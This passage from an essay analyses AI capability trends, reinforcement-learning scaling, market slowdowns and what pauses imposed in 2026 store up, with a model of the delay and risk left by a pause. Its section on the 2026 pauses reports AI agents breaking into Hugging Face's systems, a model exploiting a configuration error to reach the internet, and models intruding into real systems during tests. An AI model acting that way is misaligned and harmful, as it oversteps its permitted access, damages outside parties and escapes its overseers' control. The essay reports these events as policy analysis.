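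The tests may also favour reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for that. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

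The index also excludes the cost of an answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares a Claude model with the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. Reinforcement learning improved answers of the same length slightly, but most of the gain came from letting the model write about 30 times as much. Some of the step at o1 may therefore be a one-time change from short answers to long ones. Users got a more capable model all at once, but they paid for much more inference each time they used it.

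### Was there a stall?

The highest score barely rose for almost a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024. But GPT-4 had started well ahead of its competitors. Claude 2, Anthropic's main model in mid-2023, scored 119.5, so Anthropic had gained 7 points by the time it passed GPT-4.

Training methods also kept improving. A week after the first versions of o1 came out, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.1, compared with GPT-4's 126.2. Estimates listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that Qwen2.5-72B used little more than a third of GPT-4's training compute. But as the chip figures showed, developers had used few of these better methods in much larger training runs.

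Measurement error makes the flat year hard to interpret. GPT-4's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anywhere from 0 to 9 points. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes the same problem with another measure, on which the two models' intervals overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly better. Progress at the top of the rankings was slow that year, but calling it a capability stall goes too far.

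### An acceleration before o1

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. In its analysis of models up to December 2025, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before o1's release.

The method probably explains much of this. The analysis fits two straight lines that must meet. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, connected lines can't reproduce the jump, so the best fit has to start the steeper line before the jump for it to reach the new models' level.

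Epoch's separate lines for the two kinds of model show how large the effect could be. They are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, they meet

4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet could therefore find an acceleration early in 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

Progress may still have sped up before o1. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 to GPT-4.5's 137.6, or about 11 points a year, almost four times the rate of the previous 15 months. Reasoning models may explain some of this, since developers can train ordinary models on their outputs. Epoch AI suspects in *The promise of reasoning models* that xAI did so for the non-reasoning version of Grok 3. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an improvement,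 and it came out before o1.

Epoch's April 2026 report compared eight curves by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the three measures that accelerated, although several smoothly accelerating curves did well on individual measures. The report notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer answers within the same few months, so "reasoning" is a label for several changes at once.

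### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI system can work alone. These estimates are from METR's original set of mostly software tasks, as listed by Epoch AI.

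| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 minutes |

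Time horizons did not visibly jump with o1-preview. It was only slightly ahead of the June model, and a non-reasoning model passed it six weeks later. The uncertainty intervals for individual models are wide, however, so they could hide a small jump. Time horizons then began to grow faster, going from doubling about every eight months between GPT-4 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about every four months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5.

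The exact rate depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described the correction of a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. At a doubling every 89 days, 20% is about one month of progress. Lowering the last model's horizon by 20% in a two-year trend would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the mistake.

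### Growing from a small base

A new training method can improve quickly at first because developers have hardly spent anything on it. Suppose reinforcement learning takes a share r of the compute used for pretraining. Making it ten times larger multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
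| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase is almost free. Later ones cost nearly as much as making the whole training run ten times larger.

Estimates of how much reinforcement learning compute the first reasoning models used vary. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts it at about 20% for R1, the finished model, at a cost of around $1 million. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, but it has said that o3, released four months later, used ten times as much training compute. This almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage.

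At that pace, compute for reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year. In 2025, Epoch AI expected it to match the size of the largest training runs within about a year, then grow only about fourfold a year, like training compute as a whole. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount of capability, these gains would then come about a fifth as fast.

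If the invented company starts reinforcement learning at 1% of its pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would make the two stages equal and only double the total. The company could easily free up the chips for this by interrupting other work. A third tenfold increase would bring the total to 11 times the pretraining compute, but without new chips the company could manage only 5.5 times in the same period. A method discovered during a pause could therefore improve quickly for a short time after the restart, even if the company had bought no chips.

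### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that reinforcement learning gives poor returns once it is no longer cheap. Using 100 times as much of it raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and that matching the step from one numbered GPT model to the next takes a million times as much. He thinks developers had already made roughly one such millionfold increase by November 2025 while at most doubling their total training cost. Another would cost about a million times as much as the whole training run.

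Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts contain few points and that some charts have no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. Epoch cites Khatri and colleagues, whose training method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as the one DeepSeek used, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

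Khatri and colleagues describe the gains with an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, about the value in some of their experiments, a run achieves 10% of the possible gain with a third of C_mid and 90% with three times C_mid. Increasing compute tenfold from there adds less than another 10%, so a method that looks revolutionary in the middle of its curve can soon have little left to gain.

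A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run closely predicted the second half. But each curve applies to only one model and one set of training data. A larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and beat the smaller model's results with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, as did more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer under some training methods. A developer that keeps making such changes can move to a higher curve before the old one flattens.

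It is also hard to predict when performance will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit training results very well, because most runs end long before the curve flattens. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used to make them, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

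### The forecasts in 2026

Epoch wrote in 2025 that progress in reasoning models might slow once their compute stopped growing so fast. Ord expected one or two more jumps from making reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times larger, after which cheap increases would end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason.

The slowdown had not appeared in Epoch's index by September 2026. The record score rose about 13 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and about 16 points a year from then to GPT-6 Astra. Time horizons were also above their earlier trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to Globaia, METR's measurements had reached about 17 hours by April, although METR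 considers results above 16 hours less reliable.

None of this refutes the argument about small bases. Nobody outside the companies knows how much reinforcement learning went into the models of 2026, so it could still have been growing quickly. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggests that the company's reinforcement learning had reached the level of its pretraining by July 2025, but Epoch thinks the share was between 10% and 100%. Progress may also have continued for other reasons, such as better base models or AI systems that help with the research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The forecasts of a slowdown in 2026 look wrong so far, but Ord's estimate of the returns remains untested.

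### A step and a steeper slope

The evidence for a lasting increase in the rate of progress is much stronger than the evidence for a large one-time jump. Both the index and the time horizons rose about twice as fast after reasoning models arrived, and the index has kept that pace for two years. The best estimate from the index is a jump of about 5 points, but this depends on how Epoch classifies the models, and the jump doesn't appear in the time horizons.

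Releasing an overhang should have brought progress back to its old path, then let it continue at its old pace. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, the record score rose about 7 points. At that rate, it would have reached about 139 when o1 came out and 151 by September 2026, but the actual scores were 142.7 and about 167. So o1 more than made up for the slow year. Stored chips and base models gave the new method a fast start, but the two years of faster progress since then also needed new spending and further discoveries.

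The arrival of reasoning models may have been abrupt only for the public. OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023, and its charts show scores rising steadily as it multiplied training compute. Dated test results for its unreleased versions would show whether capability jumped inside the company or built up over a year before anyone else saw it.

Developers could separate the effects of training from those of longer answers by testing each base model and its reasoning version with the same token limits. They could also publish how much compute each training stage used in 2025 and 2026. If reinforcement learning compute had stopped growing quickly by early 2026 and capability kept rising at 14 points a year, something else was driving progress by then. If that compute was still growing tenfold every few months, the slowdown that Epoch described may still be coming.

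## Do market slowdowns and imposed pauses store up different things?

Progress did not slow in 2026, although Epoch AI and Ord had expected it to. If it slows later because reinforcement learning stops producing large gains, investors may decide that larger data centres aren't worth their cost, and companies will order fewer chips. A law that capped training runs could slow progress just as much while customers kept paying for existing models and companies kept buying chips to run them.

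### Five causes of a slowdown

The table gives the likely effects of each cause over about two years.

| Cause | Chips | Research ideas | Capital | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing returns | Orders fall, and existing chips get cheaper | Some researchers leave the field | Investors leave | Weak |
| Shortage of power or chips | The scarcer of the two limits growth | Researchers look for ways to save compute | Stays available | Strong and partly unmet |
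| Cap on training runs | Keep growing if existing models sell well | Continue in permitted runs | Stays if existing models earn enough | Grows, with unmet demand for better models |
| One company's own pause | Its fleet keeps growing at first | Continue, especially at rivals | May move to rivals | Customers may move to rivals |
| Halt to chip production | Stop growing and age | Continue more slowly | Waits or goes elsewhere | Grows, so existing chips cost more |

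Under a two-year training cap with normal purchases, the hypothetical company's stock of chips grows 16-fold, which adds 12 points. The gain falls to 4 points if disappointing returns cut its purchases to a tenth of normal, and to zero if chip factories stop production.

A shortage of one input lets the others build up. When power is short, finished chips sit unused until a data centre can run them, and a new power connection can bring many into use at once. When chips are short, power connections sit unused instead, and growth can resume only as fast as factories deliver chips.

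Higher prices work differently from a cap. AI Impacts notes that the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to a policy that slows AI by making compute more expensive. If a tax doubled the price of chips, a company with a fixed budget would buy half as many. When the tax ended, the company would still have to order the other half and wait for delivery.

The cause also affects who can end the slowdown. After a collapse in orders, any company with money and a promising method can start a larger run, as Krizhevsky and his co-authors did with two graphics cards in 2012. Under a training cap, no developer can legally do so until the cap is lifted, and then all of them can start in the same week.

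### Fibre and cancelled leases

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a well-known case of investors building too much. Companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Level 3 laid optical fibre across continents and under oceans, encouraged by a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That rate would mean more than 12-fold growth a year, but traffic was only about doubling each year. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Commonly quoted estimates from those years put the share of American long-distance fibre in use below 5%, though they differ in what they count.

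Stronger companies then bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost. VSNL, part of India's Tata group, agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea network, which had cost more than $2 billion to build. Level 3 survived the crash and bought several rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011.

If 5% of a network is in use and traffic doubles every year, the spare capacity lasts a little over four years. Much of the fibre went unused for longer, because better equipment at each end could send more data down the strands already in use. Traffic also grew more slowly in the mid-2000s than in the late 1990s, even though capacity had become very cheap. People needed time to create services, such as online video, that could use it. The slump left a huge surplus, but use did not jump suddenly afterwards. AI developers might use a surplus faster, since they could put spare chips straight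 into a larger training run without waiting for customers.

In early 2025, some investors thought a similar slump was starting in data centres. Quartz reports that Microsoft had cancelled plans for about two facilities' worth of computing power and that Amazon had paused talks on some new leases, particularly overseas. Both companies kept the deals they had already signed, and Microsoft still expected to spend $80 billion in its financial year. Analysts at the bank UBS found little evidence of a sudden drop in demand. They thought Microsoft had overcommitted during the first rush. Its spending on leases had grown 6.7-fold in two years, and it owed about $175 billion in lease payments.

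Later events support UBS's view. OpenAI's computing capacity at least tripled during 2025, and by the spring of 2026 developers were short of chips. Demand never fell, so the lease pauses are a poor test of what a market slump stores up. They are more useful as evidence of what companies cut first. Microsoft dropped early-stage projects, so the chips and buildings it had already committed to would still have arrived if demand had collapsed.

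### Cheap chips for the next idea

A market slump can therefore also leave cheap hardware behind. If capability stalls because a method is missing, someone who finds that method after the crash may be able to rent a very large number of chips at once. This is close to the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010.

The leftover chips would be fairly new, because in a stock that grows fourfold a year, three-quarters of the chips are less than a year old when orders stop. But they would become outdated faster than fibre. On the price trend Belrose uses, a dollar spent on new chips after a three-year slump would buy about 2.3 times as much computation as it did before. The old chips would still be worth using if their owners charged little enough.

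Suppose the rent for a chip falls from $2 an hour to 40 cents. At the old price, the invented company's largest run, which uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, costs $144 million. After the crash, a newcomer with the same budget could rent 150,000 chips for the same time and gain 7 points from the extra compute. If it had also found a method ten times as efficient, it would gain 17 points in one step.

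Companies can also rent out spare capacity before any crash. Emerging Europe's *Memory loss* cites a Bloomberg report of 1 July 2026 that Meta planned to rent out spare computing power through a new business called Meta Compute. xAI had already agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic. A company with a better method therefore wouldn't have to wait for a bankruptcy sale to get computing power.

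Still, a slump can't leave more chips than companies had built by the time orders stopped. If the invented company lost all its customers and gave up its experiments, it could put all 300,000 of its chips into one run, which would be ten times as large as before and add 10 points. After a two-year cap during which it bought chips as normal, it could do a run 88 times as large, worth 19 points, while keeping most of its customers. A slump also drives away investors and researchers, and Heninger expects the researchers to return more slowly than the money.

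A surplus of AI chips may not last long. If half of all AI chips were idle and customers' use doubled each year, the surplus would be gone in 12 months. Timing is a greater difficulty for safety testers, who can prepare for the day a law expires but can't know when somebody will find a missing method.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The deliberate pauses of 2026 were short and partial. OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

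OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again.

Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pauses that followed and an earlier freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring programs that a model trains on.

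| Company and time | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Testing and repair of the environments |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
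| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Training outside those environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models | 11 days | Security tests using AI agents |

The September figures come from ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

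No catch-up is visible after any of these pauses, but they were too short for one to be likely to show. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year, which is 0.4 points in 11 days and 2.3 points in two months. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than 9 points wide. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows only about 4% in 11 days, so hardly any hardware overhang could build up in that time.

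New models appeared soon after the summer pauses, but they may not show that the companies were catching up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it described its pause, and OpenAI was about to release Astra. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it is fairly certain that Fable 5.1 had finished training well before that, and that Anthropic had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development. A better test would compare the finishing dates each company had planned before its pause with the dates its training runs actually finished.

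The companies spent much of the pause on security. OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute", so the pause used computing time as well as freeing it. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and some researchers had temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards.

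Some of this work could speed up later training. During its April freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using and put those back only after repairing them. Less of the later training would then be wasted on broken tasks or on teaching models to cheat. Other changes slow later training. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If monitoring added the same proportion to all the invented company's training compute, its existing chips could do 17% less training. The company would lose 0.8 points once, or about a month of progress at its usual 10 points a year.

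OpenAI's September pause may also have slowed the search for better methods, because it covered internal inference. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on inference for coding agents. Researchers who rely on agents that heavily would get less done during such a pause unless older models could do most of the same work. A law that capped only training would let them keep using their agents.

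A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, estimates that a month's pause today puts rivals about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all its research without people, she thinks the rival might gain several months in that time. The paused company may have more chips than when it stopped but fewer customers and investors than if it had kept going, so it could restart quickly and still be behind.

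### How investors reacted to Amodei's essay

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which gave investors a reason to guess how deliberate pacing would affect chip orders. On 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell about 6% in the morning, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Nvidia fell 3.2%. The Business Times' *US stocks* reports that the index was still sharply lower at the close.

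Shares in some of the largest buyers of chips rose that morning, with Alphabet gaining almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and earn more from the ones they had. He compared this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged after the pandemic as it built fewer warehouses and kept using the existing ones.

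If Luria is right, a deliberate slowdown would become a market slowdown for chipmakers, and a training cap would store up far less hardware than it did for the invented company, whose hardware grew 16-fold. But Billy Leung of Global X Management said that pacing would not really change spending on chips, power and infrastructure, and he expected companies to use the extra time to make money from what they had built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) also cites analysts who point out that existing models could keep serving customers during a pause.

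These views depend on how much chip demand comes from using models rather than training new ones. Luria's prediction is more plausible for a long pause, since customers might eventually run out of new uses for the same models. Leung's fits a short pause better, particularly in 2026, when developers couldn't get enough chips to serve their existing customers.

Funding may change sooner than construction does. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it was an "ill-advised moment", and shares in SoftBank, one of its largest investors, fell 11%. Over the same weekend, the Chinese developer Z.ai raised another $5 billion. That fits the idea that investors move money to companies that don't slow down, though Z.ai had probably planned its fundraising before Amodei wrote anything.

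The fall in chip shares is weak evidence of what investors expected. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising that day, which tends to push shares down. Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors may still have thought a slowdown unlikely. If a slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, a 6% fall means investors raised its probability by only about 12 percentage points. A week later, the index rose 4.3% in a day as investors pointed to signs that AI spending was still growing, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

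Chip shares had also fallen without any call for a pause. The index lost 6.7% in one day in early July after the report about Meta's spare computing power. Its companies lost $2.2 trillion in value over that month, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC's American-listed shares fell 15% in July, although the company raised its spending plans mid-month. Orders and construction are therefore a much better guide than share prices to how many chips would be available when a pause ended.

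## How much delay survives the restart, and does a faster restart add risk?

Extra chips shorten the delay left by a pause only if they speed up research. Gan gives a simple equation for this effect in a paper about two promises a regulator might want to make: that the monthly risk of a catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a set number of months late.

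### From compute to months

In the model, capability advances at

research speed = model productivity × (research compute)^ε

Model productivity is how fast research goes with help from a model of a given capability. It rises as models improve, because laboratories use their own models to build the next ones. The exponent ε, an elasticity, measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. If ε is one half, four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

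The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with compute doubling every six months. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the elasticity of one half for illustration. All these inputs are judgments, not estimates from data.

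With these inputs, research speed doubles every 12 months from growth in compute alone. Model productivity adds to that, but it cancels out of the calculation because each level of capability has the same productivity whether the company reaches it early or late. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, it then needs

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / R)

months to finish. R is how much compute growth during the pause has raised research speed, and 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1, which stands for the work that 18 months at full speed would have done.

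| Compute during the 12-month pause | R | Months of work left | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice, as usual | 2 | 11.2 | 5.2 months |
| Doubles once | 1.41 | 14.4 | 8.4 months |
| Stands still | 1 | 18 | 12 months |

The 5.2-month figure matches the one in Gan's appendix. The other two rows come from the same equation, assuming that compute goes back to doubling every six months after the pause.

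If chip purchases continue as usual, a one-year pause delays the end of the scenario by less than half a year. The company recovers about 56% of the lost progress (the share s), but it does so gradually, over the 11 months after the restart.

| Milestone's date without a pause | Date with a pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
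| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The pause therefore shortens the company's lead over rivals by a full year, even though it delays the final system by only 5.2 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, that time falls from 12 months to about 5.7 after two years of compliance.

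### How firm the 5.2 months are

The surviving delay depends heavily on how much work remains after the pause, since a company with more left to do has longer to benefit from its extra compute. The same equation would leave a delay of 8.1 months if the whole scenario took nine months at full speed, but only 2.0 months if it took 36. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, with a real chance of many years, so the uncertainty about the delay spans at least 2.0 to 8.1 months.

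The surviving delay also depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. It would be 2.8 months if speed rose in full proportion to compute, and 7.6 months with an elasticity of one quarter. A later pause leaves more delay. If the company pauses at month 12 instead of at the start, it finishes 9.3 months late, because it has little work left in which to make up time.

The 5.2-month estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the company does no capability research during the pause, so no algorithmic overhang builds up. A real company that kept testing new methods would catch up faster, which would shorten the delay. The second is that compute keeps growing whatever the rule, and the third is that the company resumes with its full research team and has lost none of its practice with large runs. The delay would be longer if investors cancelled chip orders or if the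 company lost researchers or practice. The equation is more useful for showing how strongly the delay depends on chip purchases than for predicting its length.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Whether a quick catch-up is dangerous depends on the source of the risk. Bostrom distinguished two sources in 2014, and Gan bases the risk calculation on them. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. The longer people use the model, the more chances there are for a disaster. Step hazard is the risk per unit of progress, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

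If a model carries a 1% risk each month, keeping it for a year instead of six months adds about six percentage points of risk. If training its successor carries a 3% risk, the company runs that risk once, whether it trains the successor now or next year. So a pause adds to the first kind of risk, state hazard, for as long as it lasts. If the company still takes every step eventually, the pause delays the second kind, step hazard, without reducing it.

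The catastrophe in the scenario is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The AI Futures Project estimates its probability at full speed to be 75%. Other forecasts are far lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put it at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Half of the danger at full speed is state hazard and half is step hazard. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest.

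### Why a fast restart can lower risk

If safety researchers learn nothing useful during the pause, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

Risk adds up over time as cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386. Waiting a year with the first model adds only 0.028 to H, because that model is not very dangerous. After the restart, the company has more compute than it would have had at the same point without a pause, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels 1.35 to 2 times as fast. Spending less time at each level removes 0.201 from H. The step hazard doesn't change, so H falls by 0.173 overall.

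The benefit disappears if the company has a more dangerous model during the pause. Gan finds that a 12-month pause lowers risk if it starts before about month 12.8 and raises risk if it starts later. A pause starting in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. In a 36-month scenario, the turning point moves to month 30.

The direction of these results stays the same if all the hazards are scaled down. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the early pause would still lower it by about 1.2 percentage points. But the direction depends on how the danger grows with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, a pause would always raise the total risk, because the company would spend more months with dangerous models.

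Steady slowing has the opposite effect from a pause with a fast restart. If a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute instead of 50%, the scenario takes 30 months, and the company spends longer at every level, including the worst ones. If safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### What productive safety research changes

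Most people who favour a pause expect safety researchers to learn something during it. In Gan's main case, a month of safety work at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later risk. That rate comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the 75% to about 40%.

During the 12-month pause, the company's compute quadruples, so it can then follow its old schedule exactly with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. Every milestone then arrives the full 12 months late. The table compares this with a restart that uses 50%, after a pause in which the company moved its research compute to safety work.

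| Restart | Delay at the end | Risk if safety research works as assumed | Risk if it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 75% | 75% |
| Full research share | about 5 months | about 20% | about 70% |
| Old schedule | 12 months | about 15% | about 76% |

The 76% is a calculation from Gan's inputs, and the other risks come from the paper. If safety research works, the slower restart is safer because researchers get 18 more months, instead of about 11, before the strongest model arrives. If it achieves nothing, the extra months only prolong exposure. In this scenario, how fast the company restarts matters much less than what it learned during the pause. Restart speed changes the risk by about five percentage points in either case, while whether safety research works changes it by at least 50.

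Whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both risk and delay also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan caps the risk of catastrophe at about 4.8% a month and the delay at 12 months. No policy can guarantee both limits if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as assumed. One policy meets both if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It puts all compute into safety for a year, then follows the old schedule and gives safety the remaining compute. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator could not honestly promise to keep to both limits today.

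### If danger rises faster than speed

All these results assume that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. So a company that advances twice as fast runs twice the step hazard each month, but for half as long, which leaves the total the same. People who worry about an overhang usually believe instead that a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes quickly. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if they are right.

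The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this question in terms of an exponent, ζ. They study technology in general, and in the relevant part of their paper the risk per month is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Since the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/speed, the risk of crossing a level is proportional to

speed^ζ / speed = speed^(ζ − 1)

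Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

Combining this with state hazard gives the total risk of crossing one stretch of capability,

a / v + b × v^(ζ − 1)

where v is speed compared with normal, and a and b are the state and step hazard at normal speed. The table sets both to one half, as in Gan's scenario, so that the total at normal speed is 1.

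| Speed | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice normal | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Eight times normal | 0.56 | 1.48 | 4.06 |

The last row roughly matches the jump that proponents of the overhang argument fear. If the invented company gained its missing 20 points in three months, it would be progressing at eight times its usual rate of 10 points a year. That is the safest way to cover the distance when ζ is 1, but it is four times as dangerous as normal progress when ζ is 2.

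The restart in Gan's scenario is much gentler than that, since it never exceeds twice the old speed. Adding the exponent to that scenario, again with useless safety research and a pause at the start, shrinks or reverses the pause's benefit. With ζ at 1.5, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.1 points instead of 4.7. With ζ at 2, the pause raises that probability by 2.7 points. The effect changes sign at a ζ of about 1.6. Neither paper reports these figures, and they depend on all of the scenario's guesses. They suggest that danger has to rise quite a lot faster than speed before a mild catch-up becomes harmful, whereas a jump at eight times the usual speed becomes harmful at a much lower exponent.

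Even with a high exponent, going slower can increase risk, as the row for half speed shows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of their paper, conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a rate of technological growth above zero. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, this remains true as long as existing technology carries any risk. With ζ at 2 and the two hazards equal, as in the table, normal speed is the safest.

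Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that a good policy response can make fast progress safer. If society is already giving up some consumption to reduce risk, and does so optimally, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below

1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly risk falls when society gives up consumption, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the threshold is 3 instead of 1.

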